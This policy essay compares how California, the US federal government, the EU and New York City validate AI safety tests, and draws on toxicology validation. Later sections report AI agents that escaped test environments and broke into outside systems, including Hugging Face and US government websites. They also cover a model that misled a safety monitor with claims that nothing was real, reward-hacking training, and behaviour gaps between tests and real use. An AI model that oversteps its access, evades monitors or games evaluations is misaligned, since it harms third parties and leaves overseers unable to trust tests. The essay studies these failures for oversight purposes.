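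Of all the drafts, the June version came closest to giving a public body the power to accept a proxy for a stated use. A seven-member commission would write the standards that auditors applied. Its members would include two people from AI businesses, an academic, representatives of civil society and of workers, the president of the state accountancy board, and the Attorney General. They would set a minimum standard for complying with the law and an advanced standard for companies that wanted to show they did better. Outside experts could submit advanced standards for the commission to evaluate, and the commission would review every standard at least once a year.

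The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge testing methods in medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also pointed out that the bill did not say whether the commission had to follow the state's ordinary rule-making procedure, which includes public comment and court review. Both problems could have been solved. The Assembly committee suggested having specialist working groups draft individual standards and adopting them through the ordinary procedure. But in August, legislators removed the commission from the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that both houses passed the bill on 30 August, with no votes against it in the Senate, and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

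### SB 813 as signed

The final law, whose text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), keeps the IVOs but gives them a much smaller role, in which they no longer certify anything. An IVO is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing a model's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must publish its application requirements and designation criteria by 1 January 2028, but the law sets no deadline for designating any IVOs.

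Applicants propose the proxies by submitting the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they intend to use, along with their qualifications. The agency must then consider whether each applicant can assess risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

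The agency thus judges the auditor more than the test. It could refuse an applicant whose metrics looked poor, and its criteria could require evidence for each metric. But the law does not require it to rule on whether a particular benchmark supports a particular conclusion. If the agency designates a body that proposes to use the Virology Capabilities Test, that body will still decide what a score of 52% implies about the danger.

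The law also does little about methods that stop working. The 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's designation if new technology made its methods obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The law now requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must consider failure to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the body's competence. An honest auditor with good records might avoid all of these problems while still using a saturated test.

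No company has to use an IVO. A company that does can choose its own and pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition is sensible, but as in Gujarat, an auditor still has a reason to please the company that chose and pays it.

When someone claims in court that AI caused harm, an audit carried out under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California asked for in 2025, when they argued that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with independent standards. It leaves the final decision on a proxy to a judge or jury, who can hear experts criticize the test as well as defend it. But they will hear a case only after somebody has been hurt, and a catastrophe might leave few people able to sue.

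The public will see the agency's criteria. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising its standards, its methods and any changes in its funding. The IVO can redact trade secrets and information that might endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the audits.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw it as a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. OpenAI welcomed it as a step in the right direction but would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments.

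### The register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls and processes that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

AB 1405 deals with validity more directly than SB 813. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires each auditor to describe the basis for any claim about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity of its protocols". The agency will publish that description without any trade secrets. A rival auditor or an academic could then examine it and complain if it was weak. The agency can investigate complaints that an auditor has broken the rules and remove it from the register, but no official has the job of deciding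 whether the stated basis is scientifically good enough.

For covered audits, AB 1405 would require the auditor to give the company a report that lists the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. METR volunteered this kind of information about its work at Anthropic. Only the company would be guaranteed to see the report AB 1405 requires.

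Under the independence rules, an auditor can't assess a system or control that it designed for the company under audit, but it could still use a general test that it had designed for everyone, as SecureBio does. Staff can't negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a stricter version, which would have barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final text has no waiting period, so an auditor could start work for the company within days of finishing the audit.

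In its 2025 analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations noted that no California law yet required the audits the bill then covered. In July 2026, the Assembly committee found that no state law required AI audits either. The state is building the register first and hoping demand will follow. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the agency expected the 2025 version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

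Illinois legislators went further on auditing in May 2026, when they passed SB 315, which would make large developers hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. The audits would cover compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, so they would share the weakness of the requirement that California dropped from SB 53.

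### The classified American benchmark

Unlike California, the federal government sets the test and judges the results itself. President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers only models' ability to hack. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials.

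The order also set up a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The aim is partly to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers have anything similar.

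The NSA's powers in this role are narrow. By its own terms, the order can't be used to create a compulsory licence or any other requirement for approval before release. The agency can judge a model that a developer chooses to submit, but it can't demand a model or block one. It therefore acts as a government testing body, not as a regulator. Crossing the threshold leads to early access, not a ban, so a willing developer loses some time after a false alarm, while a missed danger leaves defenders unprepared.

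Within those limits, the government holds nearly every power over the proxy. Its officials name the harm, build and judge the test, and set the threshold, and they can change any of these. The order allows them to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives nobody a right to see the evidence or to appeal. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warned that classification might let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. A developer that thinks the benchmark is wrong can argue in private or decline to take part. Any president can also replace the order.

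The NSA knows more than almost anyone about how attackers break into computers, and some of what it knows is secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that publishing the benchmark in detail could help attackers assess and improve their own systems. The agency could still describe what kind of evidence links a score to real attacks.

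What the government has done since June is only partly visible:

- On 3 August the White House said that it had completed the framework by its deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
- On 4 August officials went over the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details.
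- In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the government to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.
- On 29 September the White House announced a further executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president stressed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.
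- In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reported that an official would not tell reporters which metrics would apply, how the government would disclose results or when testing would begin, because the government was still working these out with the companies. This matters for validity as well as openness, because if the largest developers help settle the metrics, they have some influence over the test of their own models, while smaller developers have none. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller and open-source developers feared the framework would entrench their bigger rivals.

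Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system, despite the order's wording. That would be right if companies felt unable to release a model without government approval. It is hard for outsiders to know whether they do, because the document setting out the terms is secret.

### The European Union's double judgement

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Computing power is easy to check, but it is a crude proxy for danger because a small model can be dangerous and a large one useless. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold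 based on other evidence, including benchmarks. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the EU's published criteria with the classified American ones.

The limit determines which developers have extra duties, not whether their models are safe. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The details are in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign must use other adequate means to show that it complies.

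The Code has the most explicit rules on validity of any of these regimes. Signatories' evaluations must have three properties:

- **Internal validity.** The result has to reflect what the evaluators meant to measure and not a flaw in how they ran the test. A hacking benchmark with impossible tasks would fail.
- **External validity.** The result has to hold in the conditions where people will use the model.
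- **Reproducibility.** Another team has to be able to repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

Signatories must also draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and reduce the chance that the model deceives its evaluators. This turns Barnett and Thiergart's assumption about elicitation into a duty. The Code is less strict about how signatories infer danger from a score. They define their own risk tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable, but they must justify both decisions to the Commission's AI Office.

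Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, but the Code has two exceptions. A developer can skip this outside testing if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it has searched properly for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce. The first is riskier because the developer initially judges that its own model is similar enough, and it may base that judgement on the same tests an outside evaluator would have questioned.

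The outside evaluators add evidence but can't veto a release. The developer still makes the first decision about release, and the Commission makes the second judgement. The Commission can ask for documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to show whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

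Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. They can come from the scientific panel, and must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI companies. This avoids several weaknesses of private auditing, because the regulator picks the experts and can fine a developer that withholds access. But the Commission isn't obliged to appoint anyone or to evaluate any particular model, so most proxies may never be checked this way.

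If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge these decisions before the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine. The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

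The public sees much less than the Commission. Signatories give the AI Office a full report on each model, but they have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summaries can leave out sensitive details.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The first serious trial of these powers concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month.

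The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the law does not cover this kind of testing. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Lawmakers meant to let laboratories experiment without regulation, and the exemption fits an unreleased model such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies. But the Act describes such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had intended to keep their agents contained. The Commission may do better to cite Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that stem from "the development" of those models as well as from their sale. However,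 the Act may not cover a model until it is on the market. The wording supports both sides, and a court may have to decide.

Even if the companies win, the exemption would weaken the Commission's power over accidents more than its power over validity. Once a developer releases a model, the Commission can examine the tests it used to justify the release. A broad exemption would matter most for models that companies use only internally. If those models never came to market, no outsider could force the developer to show that its tests of them were valid.

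### New York City's fixed metric

New York City does not let companies choose the proxy. Its Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

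The required measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30% ÷ 50%, or 0.6. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no passing score, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 can keep using the tool, although the employer may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

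A fixed metric makes audits cheap and comparable, but it prevents the auditor from asking whether the metric is right. Software that picked candidates by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1, even though it would be useless for finding good employees. The ratio also leaves out age and disability, so an auditor who noticed that a tool rejected older applicants could lawfully complete the audit without mentioning it.

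The greater problem has been the law's narrow coverage. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and the city's 2023 rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% doesn't need an audit, but it would if it swapped the two figures. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and applicants can't see the weights.

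Lucas Wright and colleagues measured the result in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool (3.3%). The 373 employers without an audit report may not have used such software, may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, or may have broken it. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders couldn't tell which explanation applied, so the absence of an audit was not evidence of a violation.

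In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. It received only two complaints about these tools in about two years.

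For AI safety, the city's experience is a stronger warning about coverage than about fixed metrics, because the few audits that appeared gave little chance to learn how well the metric worked. SB 53 and the AI Act partly avoid the coverage problem by basing coverage on computing power and, in California, revenue, both of which an official can check. But the EU Code's exception for "similarly safe" models gives some discretion back to developers, as does Anthropic's rule requiring outside review only once the company itself has concluded that a model is highly capable.

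| Regime | Who proposes the proxy | Who judges it | Who can overrule that judgement | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Nobody on validity alone; the Attorney General can seek penalties for noncompliance | The developer's framework and summaries of its risk assessments |
| California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditor | The auditor; the state decides whether to designate it | A court, after harm; the state can also end a designation | The designation criteria and, from 2029, registered auditors' basis for claiming validity, but not necessarily any audit |
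| United States: order of June 2026 | The NSA and other agencies | The same agencies; the NSA's director decides which models are covered | The president; a developer can only decline to take part | The order, but not the benchmark, threshold or framework |
| European Union: AI Act and Code | The developer, except for the limit on computing power | The developer, with outside evaluators in many cases | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | The Act, the Code and some summaries of developers' reports |
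| New York City: Local Law 144 | The city | The city, when it fixed the metric; employers judge whether they are covered | The city council can change the metric; the city can penalise an employer that wrongly claims to be exempt | A summary of impact ratios, if the employer accepts that it is covered |

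## Bodies that validate test methods, settle disputes and withdraw tests

Most current laws leave developers or auditors to defend their own choice of test. In toxicology, by contrast, one body judges whether a method for detecting harmful chemicals is sound, and laboratories then run the method on particular products without having to validate it again. A similar body for AI would decide once whether the Virology Capabilities Test is valid for a stated use, and auditors would then run it on each new model.

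### How toxicologists validate a method

Regulators relied on animal tests for decades and want good evidence before they accept a replacement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes test guidelines that help countries accept one another's safety data. *History of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test guidelines* describes validation as establishing a method's reliability and relevance for a specific purpose. A method is reliable if different laboratories get the same result from it, and relevant if that result informs them about the harm being tested for.

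In the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) brings together 17 federal agencies. It reviews evidence that others produce and recommends test methods to the agencies. Because it has no laboratories and neither develops tests nor runs validation studies (Birnbaum and Stokes, 2010, *ICCVAM*), it doesn't have to judge its own work.

A law passed in 2000 gives those recommendations some force. An agency has 180 days to respond in writing and must adopt the method unless it makes one of several findings, according to the text on govinfo. PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §285l–4* lists four:

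- The method isn't biologically relevant to the agency's goal.
- It doesn't produce data of equivalent amount or scientific value.
- The agency doesn't test that type of chemical or effect.
- The method wouldn't meet the agency's testing needs or its mandate from Congress.

The last ground is broad enough to justify many refusals, and agencies keep final authority over how they use a recommended method, according to CounselStack's copy of the law. But the text provided by the U.S. House of Representatives requires ICCVAM to publish its recommendations and the agencies' responses, so an agency that refuses a recommendation must give a reason publicly.

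The European Union's reference laboratory, EURL ECVAM, takes a test method through an initial assessment, validation studies, independent peer review and a published recommendation, according to *Air–Liquid Interface In Vitro Models for Respiratory Toxicology Research*. Anyone can submit a method. *Innovative organotypic in vitro models for safety assessment* explains that EURL ECVAM first asks a network of regulators whether the method would meet a need, which helps avoid years of work on a test that no regulator wants. The validation studies often include a ring trial, in which several laboratories run the same method on the same chemicals. A successful method can then go to the OECD, which may turn it into an international guideline.

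Regulators don't have to accept every result from a validated method. *Critical appraisal of the european commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* notes that they still decide whether the data are relevant to the problem they are assessing. Similarly, an AI validator could accept a hacking benchmark in general while a regulator decided it was a poor guide to a model built for designing drugs.

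### The skin test that replaced a rabbit test

Toxicologists used to test whether a chemical irritates skin by applying it to shaved rabbits. Two of the proposed replacements, EPISKIN and EpiDerm, use layers of human skin cells grown in a laboratory. A technician applies the chemical and measures how many cells survive. If too few do, the chemical counts as an irritant.

ECVAM, the predecessor of the EU reference laboratory, ran a preliminary study in 1999 and 2000 and then organised a full trial. A lead laboratory for each method first tested 20 chemicals under code names, so that staff couldn't know the expected results. This stage eliminated a third method, which used mouse skin. Three laboratories per method then tested 58 chemicals, of which 25 had irritated rabbits and 33 had not. Horst Spielmann and colleagues published the results in 2007. Sensitivity is the share of irritants that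 a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the same share for non-irritants.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| EPISKIN, cell survival only | 75% | 81% |
| EPISKIN, with a second measurement of inflammation | 91% | 79% |
| EpiDerm, cell survival only | 57% | 85% |

In April 2007 ECVAM's scientific committee endorsed EPISKIN as a replacement for the rabbit test. It endorsed EpiDerm only for identifying irritants, as one step in a longer testing strategy. EpiDerm had missed 43% of the irritants, so a negative result was weak evidence that a chemical was not an irritant.

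The OECD adopted a guideline for such tests in July 2010, about 11 years after the preliminary study began. EpiDerm's makers changed its procedure, laboratories checked the revised version on 20 reference chemicals, and the committee endorsed it in November 2008, only 19 months after giving its first verdict.

The figures in the table measure agreement with results from rabbits, which the trial treated as correct. In 2010 Dagmar Jírová and colleagues tested a set of borderline or disputed chemicals on human volunteers. Of 16 that irritated rabbits, only five significantly irritated people. The laboratory-grown skin agreed with the human results 70–76% of the time, compared with 56% for the rabbit test. Some of the apparent mistakes in ECVAM's trial may therefore have been errors in the rabbit results. A virology test that agreed perfectly with an older exam could likewise share that exam's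 errors.

### Whether validation could keep pace with AI

An AI test that completed an 11-year process today would have entered it in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. The skin test wasn't unusually slow. According to *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century*, developing an OECD guideline often takes more than ten years, and adoption alone takes at least two, even when no further validation studies are needed.

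AI evaluators could avoid much of this delay because they can often rerun a benchmark in days, and a national body wouldn't have to wait for dozens of countries to agree. Toxicologists are also trying to speed up validation. ICCVAM's *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (2024) acknowledges that the older model was slow and expensive in practice, and recommends fitting the evidence to the context of use instead of putting every method through every step. The revised EpiDerm's route would suit AI well, because test makers often have to replace questions that have leaked or become too easy. A validator could examine the first edition of a test thoroughly, then check each new edition on a fixed set of reference models.

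Reference models are harder to find. ECVAM had 25 chemicals known to irritate rabbits, but no one has a comparable set of models known to help amateurs start a pandemic. For some kinds of misbehaviour, developers can make a substitute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. Anthropic later reported that, in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did.

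The simulation can therefore tell at least one badly trained model from the others. But one of the eight that passed was Claude Mythos 5, which had already broken into a real company's systems during a different test. So a test may miss a model that goes wrong in an unplanned way, even if it detects one that was deliberately spoiled.

The FDA has recently moved away from requiring validation in advance. In March 2026 it issued draft guidance, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development*. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives*, a senior official explained that companies could support a drug application with data from a new, unvalidated method. The FDA can be this flexible partly because its staff examine each application and companies later test the drug in people. An AI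 regulator with few specialists and no later trial would need a separate validator more.

### Government institutes and joint testing

Government AI institutes have begun to hold something like ring trials. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes announced a pilot in which they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise, led by Singapore, covered ten languages and showed that people needed to check the automated graders' work. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents.

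This work is useful, but it mostly concerns reliability. To judge relevance as well, an institute would need specialists in measurement and in the harm itself, money for studies like the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and access to models from several developers. It would also need a law like ICCVAM's, so that a regulator could not simply ignore its recommendations.

Developers who provide access voluntarily can withdraw it from an institute that rejects their favourite test. A government might also press its own institute to approve a test on which the country's companies do well. Many institutes build tests themselves, so they might be slow to find fault with their own. UK AISI had an accident in 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. ICCVAM's separation between reviewing tests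 and running them would therefore be worth copying.

### Standards bodies

Standards bodies bring together companies, academics and officials to agree on common procedures, so they would be well suited to deciding how evaluators should run and report a test. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the test environment was properly isolated, and to check that every task could be solved. A standards committee could turn such conditions into rules for every developer.

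Such a committee would probably be worse at deciding what a score implies about danger. Its members work by consensus, and large companies can send more staff to meetings than universities or charities can. Members who disagree about whether a score is reassuring may settle on wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Committees can also be slow. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

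### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in a 2023 paper. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that did not achieve the outcomes.

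With self-driving cars, for instance, a government could set a maximum rate of serious crashes. One private regulator might inspect software while another monitors cars on the road, and after a few years the crash records would show which approach worked. The best argument for the scheme is that the government would not need to understand every method, and that private firms could pay enough to attract people who do.

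Regulatory markets are a poor fit for catastrophic risks because the government would have no equivalent of crash records for comparing private regulators. It would have to compare them on proxies instead, and somebody would still need to validate those proxies before the competition could work.

Competition could also favour lenient standards. If a private regulator had five equally large customers, losing one by rejecting its tests would cost the regulator a fifth of its income. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US government officially recognised the main agencies, but that didn't prevent the problem. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

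Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must supervise the private regulators closely enough to remove bad ones. The government could make this easier by assigning customers to the regulators, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors, and by secretly including a deliberately spoiled model among those they assess. If a regulator passed the spoiled model, the government would have reason to question its assessments. But a government that can prepare such checks and interpret the results already has much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

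### When the judges disagree

Any of these arrangements will produce disagreements, and ICCVAM's procedure is a good start for handling them. An AI regulator could be allowed to reject a validator's advice as long as it published its reasons. But the 180-day deadline is too long for AI, because a company may release several models in that time. Thirty days would be more useful, even if the first answer had to be provisional.

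Dissenting reviewers should publish their reasons too, and say which version of the evidence they saw. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed two versions of the report, published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed, and promised another if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Without these details, a company could correct one flaw and leave readers unsure which of a reviewer's criticisms still applied.

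Requiring a second reviewer's approval screens out more invalid proxies but also rejects more valid ones. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 30% of invalid proxies and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones. If both must approve a proxy and their mistakes are independent, they will accept only 9% of the invalid proxies but reject 19% of the valid ones. Reviewers who share assumptions will tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit will be smaller. The second reviewer also needs to see what the first one saw. Anthropic has given the redacted parts of a risk report to an internal stress-testing team and promised them to some outside reviewers, with a request to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Those outside reviewers would also be well placed to review a disputed conclusion.

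If the reviewers still disagree, someone has to hear an appeal, as happened in the FDA's dispute over eteplirsen, a muscle disease drug. In 2016 Ellis Unger, a senior official whose office had reviewed the drug, appealed against the drug centre head's decision to approve it. An internal board considered the appeal, and the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, then let the approval stand. Califf deferred to the head of the centre instead of making an independent scientific judgement, which weakened the appeal as a check. But the agency published both sides' arguments, and the drug stayed off the market until the appeal was over.

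An AI regulator should also decide in advance what happens during a dispute. The simplest rule is to keep existing safeguards in place until the appeal ends. A developer that wanted to lift a safeguard or release a model based on a disputed test would have to wait, which would give it a reason to supply evidence quickly. If new evidence of danger emerges, one named official should be able to impose a temporary restriction immediately. The restriction would lapse after perhaps 30 days unless a panel renewed it, so that opponents of a model could not block it indefinitely by prolonging the dispute.

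### The tests that were connected to the internet

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents in 2026 show what can happen when nobody outside the companies involved has the job of suspending a test. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. That was false, because of a mistake in how the environments were set up, and neither company knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its later reports give this sequence:

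| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | A model reached real outside systems, and nobody noticed |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test |
| 23 July | Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It had identified three incidents |
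| 27 July | It notified Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | It published its findings |
| August | It found the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR |
| 31 August | It reported that the tests had resumed under new conditions |
| 9 September | It disclosed the January incident and revised its explanation |

Anthropic stopped the tests on the day it found transcripts suggesting internet access, before it had confirmed any incident. But it only started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure, about six months after the January incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

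The first search was also incomplete. It covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of runs that turned out to have internet access, including the one from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious. METR's planned investigation was useful before it began, because preparing for it exposed the gap in the first search.

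Anthropic had the authority to suspend the tests, and it also set the conditions for restarting them and decided when to restart. The conditions are sensible: evaluators must verify that the environment is isolated, state which systems are in scope, and monitor each run as it happens. They must also give the model instructions, such as not to use the internet, instead of making claims about the environment that may be false. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, but no outsider had to agree that the new layers were enough before testing resumed.

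Anthropic later signed an agreement giving METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training and releases, but that neither was stopping altogether. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. By then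 Anthropic had stopped and restarted its cybersecurity tests once without any such instruction.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that they were not, and that it should not have inferred their beliefs from what they wrote. Anthropic had used the models' written reasoning as a proxy for their beliefs before validating it. It deserves credit for the correction, but a regulator that had closed its inquiry on 30 July would have kept the wrong explanation.

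### When to withdraw a test

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". If a test stops being sound, the decisions based on it need review. When a validator accepts a test, it should therefore announce what would make it suspend or withdraw that acceptance.

The easiest withdrawal rule to write is one based on saturation. A validator could stop accepting a knowledge test as evidence of safety once leading models match the human experts, and stop using it to rank models once their scores are too close to tell apart.

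A serious incident should trigger an immediate review of any test that might have been expected to predict it. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning that its models would behave as they did. The company had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. More tests of the usual kind might not have helped. Models reached outside systems six times in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched, or about once in 23,500. An auditor who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including one in which this happened.

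Anthropic then designed a scenario around the missing conditions, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The scenario is better at provoking the behaviour, but its validity is uncertain. An automated auditor was trying to elicit harm, and the models acted harmfully only when they expressed the view that some or all of the situation was fake, which was true. Anthropic therefore treats the absolute rates with caution. A validator might accept the scenario for comparing models long before accepting it for estimating how often they would cause harm in real use.

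The same review should cover tests of safeguards. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the transcripts, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most worrying incident. With the model's written reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model's claims that nothing was real had apparently misled the monitor too. Anyone who had accepted the monitor because it performed well on ordinary cases would have had good reason to suspend that acceptance.

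A third trigger is evidence that models behave either more or less safely in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did change its score, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions.

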